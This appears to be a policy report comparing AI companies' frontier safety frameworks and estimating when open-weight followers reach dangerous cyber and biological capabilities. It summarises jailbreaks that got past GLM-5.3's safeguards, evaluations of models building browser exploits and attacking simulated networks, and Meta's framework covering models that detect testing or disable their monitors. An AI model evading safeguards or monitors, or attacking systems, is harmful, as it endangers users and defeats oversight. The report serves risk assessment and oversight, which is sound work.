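Anthropic announced the release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under stronger safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). These include filters against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, and security meant to keep sophisticated criminals from stealing the model's weights. OpenAI first applied its High rating for biological and chemical risks two months later. The table adds four to eight months to each date, a range that covers most estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the frontier.

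| Date | Company and model | Decision | When a follower gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards | September 2025 to January 2026 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High for biological and chemical risks | November 2025 to March 2026 |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3 Codex | High for cybersecurity | June to October 2026 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Release only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability | August to December 2026 |

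By this estimate, the fastest followers had passed the first three levels by October 2026 and should reach the fourth by the end of the year.

The estimate rests on the doubtful assumption that each decision marks the moment when a model became dangerous. Anthropic's policy requires ASL-3 safeguards unless the company can show that a model is far enough below the threshold. It could no longer show this for Claude Opus 4, but it had not determined that the model needed ASL-3. OpenAI also described both of its High ratings as precautions. The leading developers' models may therefore have become dangerous later than the table implies, in which case their followers' models would too.

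It also assumes that followers trail by the same number of months in every field. AISI warns that its hacking results are not evidence about other abilities, so the two rows on weapons are less certain than the two on cybersecurity.

Finally, the lag may not stay constant. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability. A follower that kept to the old pace would take seven months longer than its usual lag to catch up, and would match Mythos Preview between March and July 2027.

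Developers further behind the frontier have more time, but less than their rank suggests. If Nvidia and Mistral each released a model in December 2026 with the same lag as before (14 and 16 months), Nvidia's would match the frontier of October 2025 and Mistral's that of August 2025. By both dates, Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer rule out that their models would give serious help with biological weapons. The August models from xAI and Meta were already close to GPT-5.3 Codex in general ability. This doesn't prove that any of these models is dangerous, but their developers can no longer cite the leaders' earlier reassuring results.

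### What tests of followers found

Outsiders have tested followers' models most thoroughly in cybersecurity, where the estimates hold up fairly well. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.3 Codex, among other models, at all four difficulty levels of AISI's short hacking tasks. A follower had caught up on those tasks with a model that OpenAI rated High, at the very start of the predicted period. GLM-5.2 did less well at attacking a whole network.

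Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, did better. A week later, the British and American institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that the model was well below the frontier. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in building attacks on 41 known software flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The strongest models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

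The institutes also ran Kimi K3 ten times on "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step network attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it completed the whole attack in one attempt. The first model to do that was Mythos Preview in April 2026, which completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16. Kimi K3 was therefore about five months behind the frontier in average performance but only three months behind in its best attempt.

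The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a way through. The result is little evidence of whether the model could attack a bank with a security team, but it is more worrying for a school or a small company where nobody checks the alerts.

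Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. In October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) described an experiment in which GLM-5.3, given only information that was public at the time, produced a working attack on each of the six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October. Just opening a web page could have let a stranger read files on the user's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

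The low price does not include preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. They spent about the same on Google's Chrome and failed to break into it, though they do not regard this as strong evidence that better prompts or a stronger open model would fail too. They told Mozilla, which makes Firefox, about an unpublished flaw the model had found, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.

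A second set of tests gave a more mixed result. GLM-5.3 completed three of the security company Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but the leading models did better. A model can evidently be half a year behind the frontier, as GLM-5.3 is on Barry's index, and still break into a current version of a browser that 200 million people use.

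The damage such models have done outside the laboratory is harder to measure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of serious security flaws disclosed in October, which some people called "Black October". Lambert saw it as part of the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But the number of flaws disclosed depends partly on how hard defenders are looking, and Lambert thought the strain on emergency responders might be a sign that the system was working.

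### Why fast followers are a separate risk

A follower's new model can be easier to misuse than a leader's model of the same ability, partly because its safeguards can be weaker. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack in the joint evaluation. The institutes tested the American models with safeguards switched off to measure their capabilities, but the public versions have them on. An attacker may well prefer a weaker model if the stronger ones refuse to help.

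Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude. Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI met no refusals from any company that hosted GLM-5.3, although they had described the work as a security exercise. A security consultant told Axios, in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past the limits on the earlier GLM-5.2.

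A company that runs its own model can make up for weak safeguards when something goes wrong by adding a filter, banning a user or withdrawing the model. AISI points out that the company permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights for download, because people can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them.

On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners evaluated the model during that time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, permanently require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of cyberattacks. Z.ai's delay was more than some companies with published frameworks have promised.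 But Z.ai had no framework as of June, so outsiders could not know what result would have made it wait longer.

Followers' models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it 71 times for the price of one attempt with Claude. Low prices matter most when a model succeeds only occasionally. Kimi K3's result suggests a one-in-ten chance of success. If every attempt had that chance, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 65% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a failed one may alert the victim, but an attacker can try another victim.

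Prices fall further once a model is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. If that also held for dangerous abilities, someone could have been running a model at the level of Claude Opus 4 at home by May 2026.

Distillation is one way for followers to catch up so quickly. A developer puts a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. The new model picks up skills that the leader found through long and expensive experiments. Distillation does not copy the filters that the leader runs alongside its model, so the follower has to build its own.

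It is uncertain how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers a simpler explanation for Z.ai's results, which is that the company is very good at its work and has been building this line of models for longer than almost anyone. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* even suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. That is plausible, because a distilled model learns only from the stronger model's outputs, and the leaders' public models refuse many hacking requests. If so, restricting access to a dangerous model slows companies that would distill it as well as criminals who would use it.

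### What the delay is good for

Defenders benefit from the months between a leader's model and a follower's. The organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes this to both stronger models and its engineers' better methods of using them.

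Five months later GLM-5.3 broke into Firefox six times, so the head start did not make the browser safe. The model worked partly from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, so a burst of repairs can briefly help attackers too. Ament and colleagues recommend delivering fixes faster, and both Firefox and Chrome now update every week. Without the repairs, though, attackers would have had many more flaws to choose from. A head start of the same length helps less against biological weapons, because a browser company can send a repair to its users within days, while a new vaccine or a stock of protective equipment takes far longer.

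Followers can use the delay as well, because the leaders publish some of what they learn. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, and the company hoped others would use the report when building their own. Anthropic trained its filters on artificial examples of harmful and harmless requests, and reported that the filters made jailbreaks much less successful for a moderate increase in computing costs. It also limited how fast data can leave its secure systems. Because model weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which gives staff a better chance of noticing. A follower that keeps its weights private could adopt both ideas without repeating the research.

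Some companies behind the frontier also sell narrow products that few dangerous people will use. Suppose one user in a million would try to use a model to do something terrible. A consumer chatbot with 100 million users would have about 100 such people, while an office tool with 100,000 users would have about a one-in-ten chance of having any. This is one reason a business supplier may need fewer safeguards than a chatbot company with an equally capable model.

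The supplier still has to test its model to learn how much harm that one person could do. The figure of 100,000 users holds only while the weights stay private.

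## Whether thinness tracks capability

If followers have thin frameworks because their models pose less risk, we would expect them to add detail as their models become more capable, and to cut back on expensive tests rather than on clear triggers or governance. If thin frameworks are mainly an easy way to signal concern for safety, we would expect their triggers to be vague, and summits, ratings and laws to prompt revisions more often than new models do.

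### Scores for twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed comparison. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, published it in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They took 65 criteria from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and weighted them by importance. They scored each framework on each criterion, from 0% if the company did not mention the matter to 100% if its commitment could hardly be better. A company that wrote "we will" scored higher than one that wrote "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks and two more checked their work, and SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores.

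The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis covers how much risk the company accepts and which thresholds it sets. Risk treatment covers safeguards, security and the tests that show when they are needed. Governance covers who makes decisions, who checks them and what the public learns.

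| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
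| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best promise on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best existing promise on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore promise much more just by copying others, although a promise that suits one company may not suit another.

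The scores are low partly because SaferAI measured a young industry against ones that have had decades to develop their methods. It also didn't adjust the scores for how capable a company's models are, so a low score for Cohere or Naver is not evidence against proportionality. The more useful questions are whether the scores rise with capability and which promises the followers leave out.

### Do stronger developers promise more?

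Frontier developers' frameworks score higher on average than those of other developers. SaferAI counted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as the frontier developers when it wrote the study. Those five average 24.8%, and the other seven average 15.0%.

With only twelve companies, a gap like this could be a coincidence. One check is to divide the twelve scores into a group of five and a group of seven in every possible way. The group of five scores at least as well as SaferAI's frontier developers in only 19 of the 792 possible splits (about 2%). But the result depends heavily on Anthropic and OpenAI. Without them, the other three frontier developers average 19.0%, four points above the rest, and the same check gives 16%, which is not unusual.

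Anthropic and OpenAI may stand out because they cared about the subject earlier, rather than because their models are more capable. Both wrote their first frameworks in 2023, before governments asked for any. Among companies that wrote theirs later, the link between score and capability is weak. xAI and Nvidia both score 16%, although xAI's best model trailed the frontier by six months on release in 2026 and Nvidia's trailed by 14 months.

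The record of which signatories published a framework fits proportionality somewhat better. All five developers that SaferAI classes as frontier published one, but only seven of the other fifteen signatories did. Z.ai is an exception, because it had no framework in June 2026, when its GLM-5.2 was already within about half a year of the best models. Nvidia, which was much further behind, had published one more than a year earlier.

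### Where the gap is widest

If followers economise sensibly, they should trail the leaders most on expensive safeguards and least on governance and thresholds. We can't tell whether they do from the averages for the four groups of criteria, because the result depends on which companies count as leaders. SaferAI's frontier list included Meta and xAI, but both were followers by August 2026.

| Group of criteria | Gap with Meta and xAI among the leaders | Gap with Meta and xAI among the followers |
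|---|---|---|
| Identification | 14.3 points | 13.3 points |
| Analysis, including thresholds | 11.6 | 8.7 |
| Treatment, including safeguards | 9.5 | 19.6 |
| Governance | 5.1 | 12.8 |
| Overall | 9.8 | 13.2 |

With SaferAI's grouping, the leaders average 25.4% on governance and the others 20.3%. Proportionality predicts this small gap, since governance mostly requires few resources. But the gap is larger on thresholds than on safeguards, the opposite of what it predicts. Moving Meta and xAI to the other group makes the gap widest on safeguards and narrowest on thresholds, as defenders of light frameworks would expect. Much of this change comes from xAI, which scored only 5% on treatment.

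Individual promises are more informative. One of the easiest to make is how often a company will test its models. Anthropic scored 100% on this criterion, and Naver scored 90% because it promised to test every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. Naver's framework is among the thinnest of the twelve, so a small company can evidently commit to a clear schedule. Yet seven of the twelve scored 10% or less.

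Companies also did badly on numerical thresholds. Eight scored 10% or less, and most described the danger level in words such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what would count as meaningful. Choosing a number costs far less than running the test, so money is a poor excuse for leaving it out. Uncertainty about the right number is a better excuse, but a follower confident that its models are harmless could still set a low number and promise to look more closely at any model that exceeds it.

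Governance scores are mixed. All of the twelve companies except xAI and Cohere explain reasonably well how they decide whether to release a model, and Amazon, Microsoft and G42 score the same as Anthropic and OpenAI on this. But eight companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored zero for having a senior executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for internal audits. Some of the richest developers leave out these measures too, so a shortage of money cannot be the main reason.

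The followers often score best on work their businesses already do. Amazon, the largest seller of cloud computing, has the highest score for securing model weights, at 74%, and names the encryption standards it uses. Microsoft, another cloud company, is second with 49%, ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI with 40% each. Nvidia scores well on safety drills. Cohere scores worst overall but best on ranking harms by likelihood and severity, which business customers would find useful. This pattern does not fit either explanation neatly. Companies seem to write down what they already know how to do and leave gaps where the subject is new to them.

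### Ambitious promises from untested companies

G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, is the most striking exception to any link between thinness and capability. Its framework came third, ahead of Google DeepMind's and xAI's. It includes a dedicated risk committee, anonymous reporting channels and a promise of annual outside audits, and it links specific security measures to each level of capability.

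SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework. It also based its criteria on a 2025 paper whose first author, Siméon Campos, co-wrote the study. Even if the researchers marked G42 fairly, a document written with SaferAI's help was likely to contain what SaferAI looks for. Without G42, the six remaining companies outside SaferAI's frontier group average 13.5%.

Stelling and colleagues gave the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria to a company outside their frontier group. Leading developers might have something to learn from these companies. But it may also be easier for a company, whether G42 or another, to publish an ambitious promise if nobody expects to have to keep it soon.

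This objection is stronger against some promises than others. Strict security for a highly dangerous model costs G42 nothing until it has such a model. A yearly outside audit costs money however weak the models are, so it is a much better sign that the company is serious, provided the audit takes place.

SaferAI could not check this because it scored only the text of the frameworks, so a careful company that writes little may score below a careless one that writes well. SaferAI also gives credit for having a process without judging its quality, so a company can earn marks for a threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model. AI Lab Watch, which also counts things like safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind.

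### xAI's disappearing numbers

xAI is a good test of whether a company's commitments grow with its models, because it has published four versions of its framework and improved its models quickly in the meantime.

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 gave only example figures for its limits. The company had not set real ones by July, when it released Grok 4, and Fortune (2025) reported that the model came without a safety report. On 20 August, xAI published its overdue new framework, along with test results in the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025).

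| Test | Example limit in the draft | Comparison score in the draft | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical virology | 15% | 22.1% (expert virologists) | 60–71% |
| Biological weapons knowledge | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) | 87–88% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 20% | 38.4% (experts) | 44–47% |
| Hacking challenges | 30% | 35% (best model of 2024) | 43% |
| Cyberattack knowledge | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) | 79% |
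| Lying under pressure | 50% | None | 43% |

Grok 4 exceeded the example figure on all five tests of dangerous knowledge and skill. SaferAI singles out the two cybersecurity results and notes that xAI removed these thresholds from the August version. xAI appears to have abandoned its limits once a model had exceeded them.

The draft's limits were only examples, so Grok 4 did not break a rule. They were also meant for judging whether a model's safeguards were adequate, but xAI tested Grok 4 with its safeguards removed. Safeguards lower a model's score, because refusing to answer a dangerous question counts as getting it wrong. The limits would make little sense for a model without safeguards, because GPT-4, a much older model, already exceeded two of them. The tests also differed slightly; for instance, the draft described a virology test with images, but Grok 4 took only the text questions.

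Still, xAI could have retested Grok 4 with its safeguards on and compared the results with limits it chose itself. Instead, the August framework set two new limits. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a public test that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally.

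These limits are clear but weak. xAI's set of restricted questions is internal, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also complains that xAI did not say whether Grok 4 had passed. Anyone can run MASK, but a model could lie 49% of the time and still pass. AI Lab Watch argues that the test has almost nothing to do with the kind of misbehaviour that could lead to catastrophe.

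xAI apparently failed to keep even to these. The Information reported in autumn 2025 that the company had broken its new policy almost immediately by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. The dispute seems to concern the honesty limit, which AI Lab Watch insisted applied to every model, whatever its use. The same precision that made the rule easy to criticise also let an outsider notice the breach.

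The rest of the August version was looser than the draft. According to SaferAI, xAI dropped its commitment to have outsiders try to defeat its safeguards. xAI had promised in the draft to notify the police immediately in an emergency, but in the August version it said only that it "may" do so.

The December 2025 version of xAI's framework kept both numerical limits, but the June 2026 version has neither. In the June version, xAI mentions thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins, so it may have recorded figures elsewhere, though readers of the framework cannot see them.

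### What improved at xAI

xAI's safeguards tell a different story from its thresholds. In the Grok 4 tests, the company was most worried about biology, where the model did better than human experts. It therefore added filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons. Outside testers judged Grok 4 weaker than a professional at carrying out a complete cyberattack, so for hacking xAI relied on training and instructing the model to refuse. More protection where the model is stronger is just what proportionality recommends.

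xAI gave the same reason for its lighter approach to hacking in December 2025. By June 2026 it had changed its mind. The new framework states that frontier models can already give attackers meaningful help, and it adds moderation filters and monitoring to the refusals. xAI also promised a full assessment of its models at least once a year, with smaller checks after events such as a new release or a serious incident. SaferAI, for its part, praised xAI's description of how someone might build a biological weapon with AI as the best in any of the frameworks.

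As Grok improved, its safeguards became stronger, but its public limits became harder to check. A defender of proportionality can point to the first change and a critic to the second. The second matters more to outsiders, because without limits they can check, it is hard to tell whether the safeguards are strong enough.

### What prompted the revisions

The timing of xAI's later versions suggests that legislation influenced them more than new models did. xAI dated the third version 30 December 2025, two days before California's law on frontier AI took effect, and stated in it that it complied with that law. In February 2026 the release of Grok 4.20 cut the company's lag from ten months to three. xAI did not publish the next version until the end of June, and much of that version's vocabulary comes from the European Union's code of practice. Both laws may have coincided with changes that xAI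 wanted to make anyway, but the company did not rewrite its framework for its biggest recent jump in capability.

Leading developers respond to legislation too. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that on 19 December Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with the Californian law. But Anthropic put this explanation in a separate document and kept revising its original policy. METR's index lists nine versions of that policy since 2023, including two in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. This pattern better fits a company revising its policy as its models improve.

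Revisions can also loosen a framework. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. SaferAI credits the company with explaining the decision at length. Google DeepMind gave less explanation when it loosened its framework in 2025. An earlier version set a threshold for AI that made AI research progress about twice as fast as in 2020–2024. The new version replaced that figure with a "substantially" faster pace. Google DeepMind also allowed itself to justify a release by comparing the risk it would add with the risk competitors' models already posed, and it stopped naming the councils that oversee the framework.

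Both companies' models were improving while they made these changes. A simple version of proportionality, in which commitments grow steadily with capability, therefore does not describe some of the strongest developers either. Rules may become harder to keep as models approach a threshold, which gives a company a reason to relax them just when they start to matter. A company may also relax its rules because it has learned that they were badly designed. SaferAI notes that outsiders cannot tell these reasons apart when a company does not explain itself.

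### Meta's second framework

Meta is the clearest case of a follower whose commitments grew. Its February 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it, adds loss of control, including models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested and models that disable the systems monitoring them.

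Meta also changed the wording of its most serious threshold. In the first version, a model reached it only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the disasters on Meta's list. A model behind the frontier could hardly ever meet that condition, because a better model from another company could usually enable the same disaster. Under the second version, a model also reaches the threshold if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to such a disaster, so being behind the frontier is much less of a reason to exempt a model.

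The consequences of reaching that level are less strict than the wording suggests. Meta may continue development if it judges the catastrophic risks acceptable, and it promises to protect the model's weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". It gives no numerical threshold for when a contribution becomes substantial.

Other additions are easier to check. Meta promises a preparedness report with each frontier release, containing test results, the time and resources testers spent eliciting dangerous abilities, and the reasons for its decision. It also assigns responsibility to two posts, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Most companies in SaferAI's study had not taken this step, which takes few resources.

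Greater capability and new legal requirements could both explain Meta's revision. Its models improved greatly between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, which would justify a fuller framework. But ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) lists requirements that closely resemble some of the additions, such as reporting risk assessments to the authorities and protecting whistleblowers. The new wording of the threshold is harder to attribute to the law, which holds companies to frameworks they write themselves, so it is the best sign that Meta was also responding to its own progress.

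### Amazon's position on testing

Companies' public statements on safety do not track capability either. According to the Chinese news report *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论* (李, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported Dario Amodei of Anthropic after he called for a slower pace in September 2026. The heads of Meta and Nvidia thought each company should assess and control its own risks. Meta was about as close to the frontier as xAI, yet the two took opposite sides.

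Amazon took a position between them on 17 September. Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) reports that the company wanted AI developers to release models only once they were fully tested and safe, but did not call for a slowdown. A spokesperson rejected the idea that the industry must choose between progress and safety, and warned of risks if it did not act "collectively".

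IT之家's *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布* (2026) reports that Amazon described rigorous testing as something every model needs before release. It also notes that Amazon's own models are not generally regarded as direct rivals to the strongest ones. Amazon could therefore have made the usual argument that companies with less capable models should have lighter duties. Its position is consistent with its framework's promise to withhold dangerous models.

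The statement did not commit Amazon to anything new, and Amazon is an unusual follower. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic by then and sells computing power and access to many other developers' models, so it has a stake in how the whole industry behaves. It can also afford tests that would strain a company like Cohere.

Moore (2026) reports in *'Get the foundation right'* that in November Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, argued that AI safety could not rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to be bold in deploying AI. A promise to withhold a dangerous model is such a brake. Garman's view is compatible with Amazon's framework if the company treats this promise as a last resort, but even a company that tests thoroughly needs to decide in advance which results would make it withhold a model.

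## Promises of fuller safeguards later

A company with weak models can do little now and make a deferred commitment, which is a promise to adopt fuller tests or safeguards when something specific happens, such as a model passing a certain test score. METR found that some companies without frontier models had adopted such policies, under which they run intensive tests for dangerous abilities only after their models approach frontier performance. If the fuller measures take effect when they should, the company saves money now without putting anyone at risk later. Otherwise, its duties stay light however capable its models become.

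### The parts of a deferred commitment

A complete deferred commitment has six parts:

- a trigger, the condition that brings the promise into force;
- a safety margin between the trigger and the level at which a model becomes dangerous;
- a test schedule, which determines how soon the company learns that a model has passed the trigger;
- a duty, which is what the company then has to do;
- a decision-maker with the authority to enforce the duty;
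- a fallback, such as a halt, in case the company has not done its duty in time.

One missing part can make the others useless. A low trigger does not help if the company tests its models only every two years, and a duty to halt has little effect if nobody has the authority to order a halt.

Frameworks typically use two thresholds in sequence, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The first identifies abilities that could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards, and the second determines whether training or deployment may go ahead. A developer that trails the frontier and has promised fuller safeguards later needs a third, lower threshold, so that it starts looking for dangerous abilities before its models have them.

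### METR's template

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy with blanks for a company to fill in, and it includes all six parts. A light set of measures applies immediately. The company must switch to the full set if any of its models reaches a limit for general ability or hazardous skills, or if it has specially trained any of them on chemical or biological data.

METR left the limits blank but listed the scores of 2024 models and human experts for comparison. The last two columns below are invented to show how the rule works.

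| Test | Skill | Scores in the template | Example limit | Example model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | GPT-4o 85.7%, o1 91.8% | 80% | 76% |
| MATH | Mathematics | GPT-4o 76.6% | 70% | 64% |
| ProtocolQA | Laboratory methods | GPT-4o 57.4%, experts 79% | 50% | 46% |
| BioLP-Bench | Errors in laboratory methods | GPT-4o 20%, experts 38.4% | 15% | 17% |
| eyeballvul | Finding software flaws | Claude 3 Opus 14.1% | 10% | 7% |
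| LiveCodeBench | Programming | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% | 40% | 36% |

The example model is below five of the six limits, but its BioLP-Bench score is enough to trigger the full measures. METR's rule is strict because models can be strong in one area and weak in another. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 7.6% on SimpleQA, a quiz about facts, while GPT-4o scored 39%. But o1-mini was among the strongest models of September 2024 on Epoch AI's general index.

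The strict rule also causes false alarms. If each of six tests had an independent 5% chance of wrongly putting a model over the limit, at least one would do so 26% of the time. But a false alarm leads to a round of closer testing, which is much less of a burden on the company than cancelling a product.

While the light measures apply, the company also forecasts when its models will pass the limits. It trains models of different sizes and measures how their scores rise with computing power. Suppose models trained with 1, 4 and 16 units of computing score 20%, 27% and 34% on a test. Each fourfold increase adds 7 points, so a model trained with 64 units should score about 41% and one with 256 units about 48%. If the limit is 45%, the company can expect to pass it between 64 and 256 units. The forecast fails if the company finds a better training method or starts from a stronger downloaded model.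 METR's later example, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), also estimates when a company may reach higher levels of risk.

The company publishes its scores with each model release, and every three to six months it discusses the scores and forecasts with an outside auditor. A bad result is harder to ignore once an outsider knows about it. When a model reaches a limit, a named person or team tells the chief executive, the auditor and the staff that the full measures now apply.

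Under the full measures, the company tests whether its model could help with chemical or biological weapons, carry out advanced cyberattacks or automate AI research. Its testers must try as hard as an attacker with full access to the model would. If they can't find reasonably strong evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability, the company must act as if the model has it. The company repeats the tests at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model using four times the effective computing power of the last one tested.

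If the company cannot confirm within four weeks of starting these tests that its security matches the model's capabilities, it stops developing frontier models until it can. Basic protection for model weights takes about a year to build, so a company that waited for the trigger before starting that work could face a halt of many months. METR also warns that the full measures may be inadequate for developers of the most advanced models.

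### Resetting the 2024 limits

As an example, METR set the general limits below the frontier of early 2024. By that standard, few of the followers with recent scores would still qualify for the light measures. Even Mistral's and Nvidia's best models score as high on Epoch AI's index as models from December 2024 and March 2025. An index score does not show a model's result on each test, but models that strong would very probably exceed at least one limit.

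The updated limits should be set below the last models that leading developers tested and found clearly short of a dangerous level. If the limits were raised to just below today's frontier, a follower could match GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity, and still have to take only the light measures.

That date differs by hazard. By May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out serious danger in biology. METR notes that even earlier, OpenAI had judged that its deep research models, without safeguards, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. A sensible limit for biology would therefore use models from 2024 or the start of 2025. The limit for hacking could use somewhat later models, because OpenAI's High rating dates from February 2026. A reset would give followers about one extra year of progress in biology and perhaps two in hacking, although the frontier has advanced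 for almost three years.

G42's framework includes a similar comparison. G42 presumes that its model is below a threshold if the model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that is "definitively below" that threshold. This lets a company behind the leading developers do much less testing, but in biology the leaders' newest models are no longer suitable for the comparison.

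The company would also have to redo some of the measurements, because METR took its reference scores from different sources. GPT-4o's result on ProtocolQA combines 32 answers to each question, while its result on BioLP-Bench comes from a single attempt. OpenAI tested o1 on BioLP-Bench with safeguards on, so refusals may have lowered its score. The LiveCodeBench figure covers only problems from April to June 2024. The company should run the reference model and its own model on the same questions, with the same number of attempts and without refusals.

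Limits based on comparisons with human experts stay valid longer. A limit of 15% on BioLP-Bench is well below expert level whichever company leads, so the biology limits may need the least resetting.

### What five companies promised

The table divides the promises of five companies into the same six parts. The Naver column describes the 2024 framework, which the company has since replaced.

| Part | Magic | Naver (2024) | Microsoft (2026) | Amazon | Nvidia |
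|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 50% on LiveCodeBench | Model counts as "frontier AI" | "Frontier capabilities" on general benchmarks | The dangerous ability itself | Model exceeds the most advanced in existence |
| Safety margin | Trigger near the level of a leading 2024 model | None stated | General skills serve as an early warning | None stated | None stated |
| Test schedule | End of a training run | Every three months, or after a sixfold performance increase | During and after training, before release, and at least every six months | During training, before release and before major updates | Periodically and after significant changes |
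| Duty | Add full tests and planned safeguards to the policy | Assess loss-of-control risk | Run deeper tests, then add safeguards if risk is high or critical | Add safeguards before release | Complete a detailed assessment and restrict access to weights |
| Who decides | Nobody named in the clause | Board or its risk committee | Executive officers or their delegates | Senior leadership | An independent committee |
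| Fallback | Halt development until the tests are ready | None stated for loss of control | Pause development and deployment | Withhold the model | Pause development "when necessary" |

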